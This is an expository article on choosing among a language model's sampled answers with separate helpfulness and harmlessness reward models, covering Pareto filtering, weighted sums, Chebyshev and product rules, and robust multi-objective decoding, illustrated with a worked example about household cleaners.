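# Choosing Among a Language Model's Answers with Several Reward Models

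## What does choosing among sampled answers with several reward models involve?

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling program draws one at random. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

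where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Because of the random draws, the same prompt yields a different answer on almost every run. Some runs produce a careful answer, others a curt or mistaken one, and now and then a harmful one.

An operator can use this variation without retraining any model. The operator draws several complete answers, called candidates, from the unmodified language model, called the reference policy. Reward models, each trained to rate answers for one quality such as helpfulness, then score the candidates, and the operator sends one to the user. With one reward model, the operator can simply send the candidate with the highest score. With two, the most helpful candidate is often not the most harmless, so the operator needs a rule for choosing.

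### How a reward model learns to score

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer themselves. Developers therefore show annotators a prompt with two answers and record the preferred one, $y_w$, and the other, $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring $y_w$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

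$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 means that annotators should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95%. To build the reward model $r$, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimize the average of

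$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the collected pairs. This loss is large when the rejected answer outscores the preferred one, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap widens in the right direction.

The loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pairwise data can therefore identify only differences between scores. A score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Rho and Lee (2025) note in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that a system relying on such scores may return the least bad of many unacceptable answers, because its training included no information about what is acceptable.

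The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the proportion of answer pairs that it ranks correctly (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*). Accuracy depends heavily on how far apart the answers are in quality. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its family of chat models, shows that Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of pairs when they had called one answer significantly better. When they had called it negligibly better or were unsure, the figure was 54.7%, not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

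### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use a reward model at inference time is best-of-N: sample $N$ candidates independently from the reference policy and return

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i).$$

A larger $N$ raises both the expected score and the compute needed to generate the answers. The scores have an arbitrary zero point, which doesn't affect the choice here because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. The zero point matters when a rule compares a score with a fixed number or with a score from another reward model.

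*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, tested the method by having each of 113 reward models choose among $N = 16$ answers per prompt, all sampled from one 8-billion-parameter model. The tasks included mathematics, coding and factual questions. At least at this sample size, reward models with higher benchmark scores also tended to choose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average benchmark score and the average score of the answers it chose.

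A known danger at larger $N$ is overoptimization, which means selecting so strongly on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one large reward model in place of human judges and optimizing against smaller reward models trained to imitate it.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness get separate models

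A developer could ask annotators which answer is better overall and train one reward model on their replies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared this with asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers' agreement rate was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness, but 61.65% for a single overall preference. One of the paper's examples suggests why. In response to a question about how to become a serial killer, one answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while another is complete and well organized. The second is more helpful and the first is safer, and both judgments are easy. Choosing the better answer overall is harder because each annotator has to weigh helpfulness against safety without being told how much weight to give each.

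Meta gave a similar reason for training two reward models for Llama 2, but its accuracy figures only partly support the decision. The helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness pairs, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. The safety model was only slightly more accurate on the safety pairs, at 64.5% compared with 62.8%. Meta had included some safety data in the helpfulness model's training, which may explain that model's high accuracy on the safety pairs.

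The sharpest contrast comes from Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on a public set of human comparisons, some on its helpfulness part, some on its harmlessness part and some on both. One of their tests, XSTest, contains prompts that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The figures are the share of cases that each kind of reward model ranked correctly:

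| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two goals interfere with each other inside a mixed model, which often does worse than a specialist on the specialist's own prompts. In the table, though, each specialist is close to useless on the other's prompts, and only the mixed model is tolerable on both. Scoring each goal with a separate model gives more accurate scores for that goal but leaves all of the balancing between goals to the selection rule.

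Separate reward models can also be trained in different ways. Dai and colleagues call their harm scorer a cost model because a higher score means a more harmful answer. They trained it on pairwise comparisons and on labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, with an extra loss term that pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas a plain Bradley–Terry score has no meaningful zero point. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) similarly used 66,000 preference pairs to train its helpfulness model and individually labelled answers to 106,000 prompts to train its safety model.

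### Choosing answers or guiding tokens

Reward models can also intervene while the answer is still under construction. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer $V$, which looks at an unfinished answer and estimates the reward it will earn on average if the reference policy completes it. At each step they then sample the next token $z$ with probability proportional to

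$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{<t},\, z)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the scorer steers. A coarser version draws $K$ continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the best prefix score, and carries on from there. If the block is long enough to hold the whole answer, this is best-of-N again, with $K$ in place of $N$.

Guidance lets the user start reading after the first block, and Mudgal and colleagues used it to match the reward of best-of-K with up to ten times fewer samples. But it requires training a prefix scorer, which has to judge unfinished sentences.

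Guidance still requires a way to combine scores. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) train one such scorer per objective and recompute the weights at every block so that the objective doing worst gets the most weight. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), the user supplies the weights. Choosing among complete answers involves the same decisions, but they are easier to see because the reward models score finished text and anyone can compare the candidates and check how a rule chose among them.

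### Six candidates, five choices

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The reference policy generates six candidate answers, and two reward models each score them from 0 to 10, where higher is better. A candidate's two scores form its score vector. Candidate A explains the reactions in more detail than anyone needs for safety. Candidate E is a refusal that includes the number of a poison helpline. The others fall between these two.

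| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| F | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Best-of-N on helpfulness alone returns A. If the operator requires a harmlessness score of at least 4, A is excluded and B is the most helpful candidate left. Choosing the candidate whose lower score is highest returns C. Weighting the two scores equally returns D, whose scores add up to 13. Ranking by harmlessness first, and using helpfulness only to break ties, returns E.

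F loses under all of these rules because C and D each beat it on both scores. F is therefore dominated, and the five candidates that nothing dominates form the Pareto set. The scores alone don't determine which of those five is best. The rules disagree only because they use the same scores differently.

### What one number leaves out

Collapsing the scores, or scalarization, means replacing each answer's score vector with a single number and ranking the answers by it. One way is to add the scores, as in the table, and another is to multiply them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used multiplication in training GPT-5. One model scored safety from 0 to 1, another scored helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward was the product, so a clearly unsafe answer received a reward of zero however helpful it was. OpenAI used the product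 as a training signal, but the same calculation can rank finished candidates. With the scores above divided by ten, it selects D at 0.40, ahead of C at 0.36.

B and C both sum to 12, though one is lopsided and the other balanced, and a later step that receives only the total cannot distinguish them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes further losses. Some good compromises may not be favoured by any choice of weights, and C is one of these. Some strict priority orders have no equivalent single score. A system that has kept only the total also cannot adapt when priorities change, whereas an operator who has stored the score vectors can rerank the same six candidates immediately.

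A reward model trained on overall preferences also combines several qualities into a single score, but the weighing happens earlier, when annotators compare answers. Each annotator weighs the qualities in their own way, and the weights are not recorded.

Keeping the scores separate postpones weighing them against each other but cannot avoid it, because the user gets one answer. Even if a procedure abstains when no candidate passes, as *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) allows, the user still gets a refusal. The rules differ in where a value judgement enters. Equal weights treat a point of harmlessness as worth a point of helpfulness. With a pass mark, the judgement lies in where the mark is set, and moving it from 4 to 5 changes the choice from B to C. Putting harmlessness first means that no gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of harmlessness,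 however small. The worst-score rule also involves a judgement, though it looks neutral, because it treats a 6 from one reward model as worth the same as a 6 from the other.

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper, argues for separating objectives that people may trade against each other from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. The distinction is useful, but reward-model scores don't determine whether harmlessness should be an objective or a constraint. Meta treated it as a bit of both in the reinforcement learning that produced Llama 2's chat models. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially risky or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

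## Which answers remain if only those beaten on every score are discarded?

An operator can discard some candidates before deciding how much harmlessness is worth. Among the six answers about household cleaners, F scored lower than C on both qualities, so no view about their relative importance makes F the better answer. In general, with reward models $r_1,\dots,r_K$, candidate $y$ dominates candidate $y'$ when

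$$r_k(x,y) \ge r_k(x,y') \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad r_k(x,y) > r_k(x,y') \text{ for at least one } k.$$

Discarding every dominated candidate leaves the Pareto set, which can include two candidates with identical scores, since neither dominates the other.

This filter uses only the order of the candidates on each score, so the reward models need no common scale. Doubling every harmlessness score, for example, leaves the Pareto set unchanged. But the filter can keep a harmful answer. Candidate A has the highest helpfulness score, so it would stay in the set even if its harmlessness score fell from 2 to 0.

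The filter is also redundant before many selection rules. A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated candidate, because the candidate that dominates it has a higher sum. Filtering first matters when the next step could return a dominated candidate, as a random draw could, or when a person has to look through the candidates.

### Finding the Pareto set

The simplest algorithm compares every pair of candidates and removes any candidate that another dominates. $N$ candidates form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair needs up to $K$ score comparisons, so the running time grows as $KN^2$. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, which take negligible computation to compare compared with generating the sixteen answers.

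With two scores, sorting reduces the time to order $N \log N$. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) explains this for comparing models by accuracy and efficiency. The program sorts the candidates from most to least helpful, then keeps each one only if its harmlessness exceeds the highest so far. For the six cleaning answers, the order is A, B, C, D, F, E, with harmlessness scores of 2, 4, 6, 8, 5 and 9. The program discards only F, because its score of 5 is below D's 8.

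### How many candidates survive

Suppose the $K$ scores are independent and never tie. Let $M(N,K)$ be the expected size of the Pareto set. With one score, only the top candidate remains, so $M(N,1)=1$.

For more scores, rank the candidates from highest to lowest on one of them. Only candidates higher in the ranking can dominate the candidate in position $i$, so it survives if none of the $i-1$ above it dominates it on the other $K-1$ scores. Those scores are independent of the ranking. Each of the top $i$ candidates is therefore equally likely to belong to the Pareto set that these $i$ form on the other scores, and that set has $M(i,K-1)$ members on average. The candidate in position $i$ survives with probability $M(i,K-1)/i$, and adding up the positions gives

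$$M(N,K) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M(i,K-1)}{i}.$$

With two scores this is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1N$. The formula gives these expected numbers of survivors:

| Number of scores | 16 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 77.1 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 183.8 |

With eight independent scores, the filter discards on average fewer than one of sixteen candidates, because a given candidate beats another on all eight with probability $1/2^8$ and sixteen candidates form only 240 ordered pairs.

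The mathematics goes back to 1966, when Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Milton Sobel studied the number of "admissible points" in a random sample. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) derives the same sum differently. If candidates arrive one at a time, the number that no earlier candidate dominates on $K$ scores has the same distribution as the size of the Pareto set with $K+1$ scores, because the order of arrival acts as an extra score.

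For large $N$ and a fixed number of scores, the expected number of remaining candidates approaches $(\log N)^{K-1}/(K-1)!$, a result that Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, trace to the 1966 work. The approximation is poor at the sample sizes used for choosing answers. For 16 candidates and three scores, it gives 3.8, while the exact value is 6.5. Ilienko and Jin's own result is that the filter discards few candidates once the number of scores is near $K = 2\log_2 N$. The number discarded then approaches a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 1 at exactly that value of $K$. This threshold is 8 scores for 16 candidates and 16 scores for 256, and doubling the number of candidates raises it by only two scores.

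### Correlated and noisy scores

Scores from different reward models are seldom independent in practice, and this affects how many answers remain. Only one remains if two reward models rank the answers identically, and all of them remain if the two rankings are in opposite orders.

Moderate conflict between two scores leaves more survivors than independence does. If the scores are spread evenly over a triangle in which their sum cannot exceed a fixed total, their correlation is −0.5. Any candidate that dominates a given one must lie in the smaller triangle above and to the right of it. Averaging over all positions gives 6.1 survivors out of 16, compared with 3.4 for independent scores, and 27.4 out of 256, compared with 6.1. For $K$ scores whose sum is capped in this way, *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) shows that the number of candidates undominated on arrival grows as $N^{1-1/K}$,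 much faster than any power of $\log N$. The six cleaning answers conflict even more, with a correlation of −0.86, and five of them survive, whereas independent scores would leave 2.45 on average.

Human labels suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more than most pairs of qualities. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts how often different qualities favour different answers to the same prompt. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness disagreed on 53.83% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected if the labels were independent. In HelpSteer, whose five qualities include correctness and verbosity, at least two of the five disagreed on only 17.94% of pairs, compared with about 94% expected under independence. Ties aside, the filter could therefore discard one answer from 82% of the HelpSteer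 pairs but only 46% of the BeaverTails pairs.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured a correlation of 0.98 between reward-model scores for helpfulness and correctness, and −0.16 between helpfulness and verbosity. These correlations are hard to interpret because they come from one answer per prompt, whereas a selection rule compares several answers to the same prompt. The human labels for the same dataset do compare answers to the same prompt, and in them helpfulness and verbosity favoured different answers in only 22.6% of pairs.

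Errors in the scores can wrongly add or remove candidates, because a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. If the helpfulness model overrates D by one point, D ties with C on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness, so C drops out of the set. If the model overrates F by more than two points, F enters the set. Independent errors also pull the correlation between scores towards zero, which enlarges the set when the true qualities are positively correlated and shrinks it when they are negatively correlated.

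Requiring a minimum lead before discarding a candidate would keep C, but it would also keep more candidates like F. Repeated measurement can remove random noise, but it can take many samples. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which compares language models rather than answers, reports that finding a four-member Pareto set among 64 simulated models took about 94 million samples on average. Repetition doesn't help with a reward model's systematic error, since scoring the same text again normally returns the same number.

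### Picking one of the survivors

The operator still has five cleaning answers and can send only one. Several methods use the shape of the set to choose it. The table shows their calculations, and the paragraphs below explain them.

| Candidate | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Distance to (9, 9) | Distance from the line A–E | Hypervolume contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2 | 7.0 | 0 | 2 |
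| B | 8, 4 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 4 |
| C | 6, 6 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| D | 5, 8 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 6 |
| E | 2, 9 | 7.0 | 0 | 2 |

The ideal point combines the best value of each score, here (9, 9), and the operator returns the candidate nearest to it. By straight-line distance, that is D, which is slightly closer than C. If distance is instead the larger of the two shortfalls, C is nearest, at 3 to D's 4. The ideal point also depends on which answers are sampled. If the language model produced a seventh answer with 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, nobody would send it and the rule wouldn't select it, but the ideal point would move to (10, 9) and C would replace D as the nearest candidate by straight-line distance.

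The knee is the point on the curve of surviving answers beyond which giving up more of one quality gains much less of the other. Moving from C to D loses one point of helpfulness and gains two of harmlessness, while moving from D to E loses three and gains one, so D is the knee. A common way to find the knee is to draw a straight line between the two extreme answers and take the answer farthest above it. This is equivalent to choosing the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores, with weights that depend on which extremes the language model happened to generate.

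Sixteen independent samples with two scores leave three or four survivors, too few to form a useful curve. Even with longer curves, *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) picked points near the knee by hand, because automatic methods can react to sampling noise and small changes in the curve.

Hypervolume measures a whole set. For a set $S$ of score vectors and a reference point $z$ that is worse than all of them, *Panacea* (2024) defines it as

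$$\mathrm{HV}(S) = \mathrm{Vol}\{\,v : z \le v \le s \text{ for some } s \in S\,\}.$$

With two scores, hypervolume is the area under a staircase. The five survivors cover an area of 58 from the reference point (0, 0), and a candidate's contribution is the area that would be lost without it. D contributes the most, but this depends on the reference point. Moving it to (−5, −5) raises the contributions of A and E to 7 each, ahead of D's 6, and there is no reason to prefer either point when the reward models' zeros are arbitrary. Duplicates also change the result. If the language model generates a second answer with D's scores, removing either copy loses no area, so both contribute nothing and B wins from the original reference point. Contribution is therefore a poor measure for choosing a single answer, though it is a sensible one for assembling a varied collection.

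Drawing at random from the undominated answers requires no scale or reference point. But it returns A one time in five, and over many draws it averages 6 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness, while always returning C gives 6 and 6. A random draw can therefore do worse on average than always returning one of the undominated answers.

Voting avoids adding the scores. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout tournament in which several verifiers, each judging one aspect, decide every match by majority. With only two verifiers, the vote cannot choose between two undominated answers with different scores, because each gets one vote. With three or more, the outcome can depend on how the candidates are paired. A dominated answer can even win if another candidate has already knocked out the answer that dominates it.

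The operator can also let the user choose. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls models that present a spectrum of reasonable responses "Overton pluralistic". *ParetoChat* (2026) lets a user explore trade-offs in conversation, though its options are solutions to an optimization problem rather than chat answers. In its example, the user starts from a balanced delivery plan, asks for delivery in around 30 minutes, finds the extra cost too high and settles on a plan between the two. This works because the same person pays the cost and gets the faster delivery. But when an answer could help the user harm someone else, showing A beside D leaves the choice to the person with the least reason to choose D.

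### Pareto sets in published work

Hardly any published experiments select a language model's answers by Pareto set. The clearest example is *PFE-SELF-RAG* (Hosseini and Eftekhari, 2026), which modifies Self-RAG, a system that retrieves documents, writes several candidate answers and rates each one for relevance, support from the documents and usefulness. Self-RAG adds these ratings together using hand-set weights. *PFE-SELF-RAG* instead uses the harmonic mean of support and usefulness as one score and relevance as the other, then returns every undominated answer from a pool of at most five.

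Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on PopQA, 1.6 on ARC Challenge and 4.3 on TriviaQA, all question-answering benchmarks, and by 0.6 on PubHealth, which tests fact-checking of public-health claims. Part of the gain may come from returning more than one answer, since five candidates with two independent scores would leave 2.3 on average, and each extra answer is another chance to include the right one. The ratings came from the system's own critique, not from separate reward models, so the experiment is weak evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness.

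Li and colleagues used a stricter test to build training data. They kept a new answer only if it beat both original answers on every score, including some for mixed objectives. When several answers passed, they chose the one with the highest average reward.

In other work, the Pareto set contains prompts or whole models. *CRAFT* (2026) keeps prompts with different balances of accuracy and cost for the next round of its search. Singh (2026) did the same in *MAGE* with accuracy, brevity and safety, and found that three candidate prompts were too alike for the Pareto set to be informative, but five were enough.

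Most alignment papers use Pareto sets and hypervolume to evaluate trained systems. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), for example, averages each system's scores over all test prompts at eleven settings of the weights, then counts the undominated averages. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, computes hypervolume by multiplying each model's normalized improvements over the base model, so a small loss on one score can cancel a large gain on another. Training for legible text alone raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32, which made the hypervolume zero.

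Choosing an undominated answer each time does not guarantee the best average scores. If an operator sends A to one user and E to another, from the same six candidates, both answers are undominated, but they average 5.5 on each score. Sending C to both users would average 6 on each.

### Leaving the choice until deployment

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a practical reason for keeping the scores apart. People want different balances of qualities and their preferences change, but retraining a large model for each balance is infeasible. The paper therefore proposes that training should produce reusable representations of objectives and safety limits, and that the trade-offs should be controlled at deployment. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind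 in *PARM*. The user supplies a weight for each quality, and a small reward model conditioned on those weights guides a frozen language model as it generates text.

Someone must still supply the weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) questions what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean and warns that such numbers can misrepresent complex preferences. It instead proposes approximating the range of good trade-offs in advance, without asking users for weights, but an operator who must return one answer still needs a way to pick a point in that range.

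Waiting until deployment to weight the scores is most useful when the person choosing the weights knows something the developer didn't, such as whether the reader is a chemist or a child. This is a weaker reason to let users set the weight on harmlessness, because other people may bear the harm. The operator can still adjust that weight at inference time without leaving the choice to the user.

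## What does a weighted sum choose, and what can it never choose?

The usual way to turn a score vector into one number is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Most studies that align language models with several objectives reduce the rewards to a single number, as *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes, and fixed weights are the simplest method. This linear scalarization gives candidate $y$ the total

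$$S_w(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

and the operator returns the candidate with the highest total. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so making them add up to 1 loses nothing. With two scores, one number is left to set: the weight $w$ on helpfulness, with $1-w$ going to harmlessness. The ratio $w/(1-w)$ is an exchange rate. At $w = 2/3$, a point of helpfulness is worth two points of harmlessness, assuming that the two scales are comparable.

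For the six answers about household cleaners, the choice depends on $w$ as follows:

| Weight on helpfulness | Choice | Helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | E | 2, 9 |
| 1/4 to 4/7 | D | 5, 8 |
| 4/7 to 2/3 | B | 8, 4 |
| Above 2/3 | A | 9, 2 |

Two candidates tie at each boundary. For example, D's total, $8-3w$, equals B's total, $4+4w$, at $w = 4/7$. C scores 6 on both qualities, so its total is 6 at every weight. The highest total among the other candidates never falls below about 6.29, the value that B and D share at $w = 4/7$. So no weight selects C, even though no other candidate dominates it.

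### Which candidates the weights can reach

If we plot each candidate with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, candidates with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. A higher total moves the line outwards, and changing the weights tilts it. The weighted sum selects the last candidate the line touches as it moves outwards. That candidate must lie on the edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. C sits in a shallow dent between B and D, so no choice of weights selects it. If its helpfulness were 6.5 instead of 6, it would lie on the line joining them.

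Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) state the converse for sampled candidates in *Swiss-Knife*, that every candidate on the hull of the Pareto set has some weights that select it. *ParetoChat* uses the standard terms, calling an undominated point "supported" if some weights can select it and "unsupported" if none can. Weights can reach every undominated option if the attainable scores, together with everything worse, form a convex set, a theorem restated in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). A handful of separate answers forms such a set only if one of them is at least as good as all the others on every score.

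This matters more when the scores conflict more strongly. For two independent scores with uniform distributions, varying the weights can select about $1 + \tfrac23(H_N - \ln 2)$ different candidates on average, where $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$. That is 2.8 of the 3.4 undominated answers among 16 samples, and 4.6 of the 6.1 among 256. When the scores conflict, as in the earlier example where they are distributed evenly over a triangle, 256 samples leave 27.4 undominated answers on average. Their convex hull has only about 12 corners, including some that only negative weights could select.

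Weighted sums also tend towards extremes. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that if the Pareto set curves inwards along its whole length, a weighted sum can return only the set's two ends. A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in the answer, which *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes as abrupt switching. For example, raising $w$ from 0.57 to 0.58 replaces D with B and lowers the harmlessness score from 8 to 4.

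### Replacing C with a coin toss

An operator willing to randomize may not need C. Tossing a fair coin between B and D gives average scores of (6.5, 6), which dominate C's (6, 6). Choosing B 40% of the time and D 60% of the time gives averages of (6.2, 6.4), which are higher than C's on both scores.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the same point with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None dominates another, but an even mixture of the first two averages (1.5, 1.5), which beats (1, 1) on both scores. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result that once policies may randomize, their average scores form a convex set, so every undominated average maximizes some weighted sum. If only expected scores matter, then, it is enough to consider the answers that a weighted sum can choose and random mixtures of them.

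Averages also matter without a coin flip, because an operator answers many prompts. If the operator uses the same positive weights for all of them, no other rule that chooses from the same candidates can have better averages on both scores. Such a rule would have a higher average weighted total, which is impossible because the weighted sum already picks the highest total for every prompt. Fixed weights therefore avoid the waste described earlier, when sending A to one user and E to another gave worse averages than sending C to both.

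The objection is that each user receives a single answer, not an average one. Half the users in the coin toss get B, which scores only 4 on harmlessness, and they don't benefit from other users getting D. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes between applying the utility function $u$ to a policy's average scores, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf r])$, and averaging the utility of single outcomes, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf r)]$. A commuter with a flexible employer can judge a route by its average journey time, because early days make up for late ones. A commuter who is fined for every late arrival can't, and a patient who will receive a treatment only once can't judge it by its average outcome. The two calculations agree whenever $u$ is linear.

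The disagreement therefore depends on whether each lost point of harmlessness adds the same expected harm. If it does, two answers scoring 4 and 8 do as much expected harm together as two scoring 6, and the coin toss is better than C. But suppose answers scoring 8, 6 and 4 cause injury with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The coin toss then has an average risk of 5.05%, about five times C's. Using injury probabilities instead of harmlessness scores in the weighted sum would also put C on the convex hull, so some weights would select it.

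Average scores suit small harms that accumulate across many answers, such as a rude tone. But a single answer can cause serious harm by itself, for example by giving instructions that lead someone to produce a toxic gas. For harms like this, the operator needs to judge each answer individually unless they can convert its score into expected harm.

### Rules that can return C

In a weighted sum, a one-point gain in any one reward counts the same whether its score was already satisfactory or unacceptably low. Several slightly good scores can therefore hide a critically low one. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) identifies both problems and proposes transforming each reward around a minimum desirable value before summing.

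Other rules replace the sum altogether. The weighted Chebyshev rule takes an ideal point $z^*$ and returns the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\arg\min_{y}\ \max_k\ w_k\,\big(z_k^* - r_k(x,y)\big).$$

With equal weights, this is the measure by which C was nearest to the ideal point (9, 9), with a largest shortfall of 3. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1, the rule returns E up to a weight of 1/8, then D up to 3/7, C up to 5/8, B up to 7/8, and A above that.

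The operator can reach any undominated candidate by setting each weight in inverse proportion to that candidate's shortfall on the corresponding score. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) restates the theorem that positive weights can reach every weakly Pareto-optimal solution, whether or not the problem is convex. A weakly Pareto-optimal answer can still be dominated. For example, a seventh answer scoring (6, 7) would dominate C, but both would have a largest shortfall of 3, so the rule could return either. Breaking ties in favor of the higher sum of scores fixes this.

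The worst-score rule picks the answer whose lowest score, $\min_k r_k(x,y)$, is highest. This is the Chebyshev rule with equal weights and the same ideal value for every score, so it also returns C.

The product of gains rule maximizes $\prod_k (r_k(x,y) - d_k)$, where the fallback point $d$ is the scores that the user would get without any selection. The result depends heavily on the fallback. With $d = (0,0)$, the rule is the plain product used earlier, which selects D. If the fallback is instead the average of a single random draw from the six answers, 5.67 on each score, C is the only candidate that improves on both. The operator must first exclude any candidate that falls below the fallback, because two negative gains multiply to a positive number. Otherwise, the dominated candidate F would beat C by 1.11 to 0.11.

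*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives a related rule from probabilities. It counts an answer as good on one quality if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and aims for answers that are good on all qualities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward for quality $k$ is $\Delta_k$ higher than the reference's is good on that quality with probability $\sigma(\Delta_k)$. If the judgments are independent, the probability that it is good on all qualities is the product of these. Leads of (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the same sum, but their products are 0.53 and 0.26, so this rule chooses the more balanced answer.

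### A game between the weights and the policy

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding, the method of Son and colleagues, tries to protect the worst objective without asking anyone for weights. It builds the answer in blocks of tokens and predicts the final reward for each objective $g$ with a value function $V_g$, the prefix scorer described earlier. The method treats the choice of the next block as a game. The policy $\pi$ tries to raise the weighted value, and an opponent sets the weights to lower it:

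$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ moves from the reference policy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the values relative to this divergence. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the objective with the lowest expected value, so the policy has to raise that value.

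The order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't affect the solution, because the expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. For fixed weights, the best policy samples block $z$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp(\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(z))$. Substituting this policy into the game leaves a convex problem in the weights alone:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\ \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(z)\Big)\Big].$$

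At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and no other objective has a lower one.

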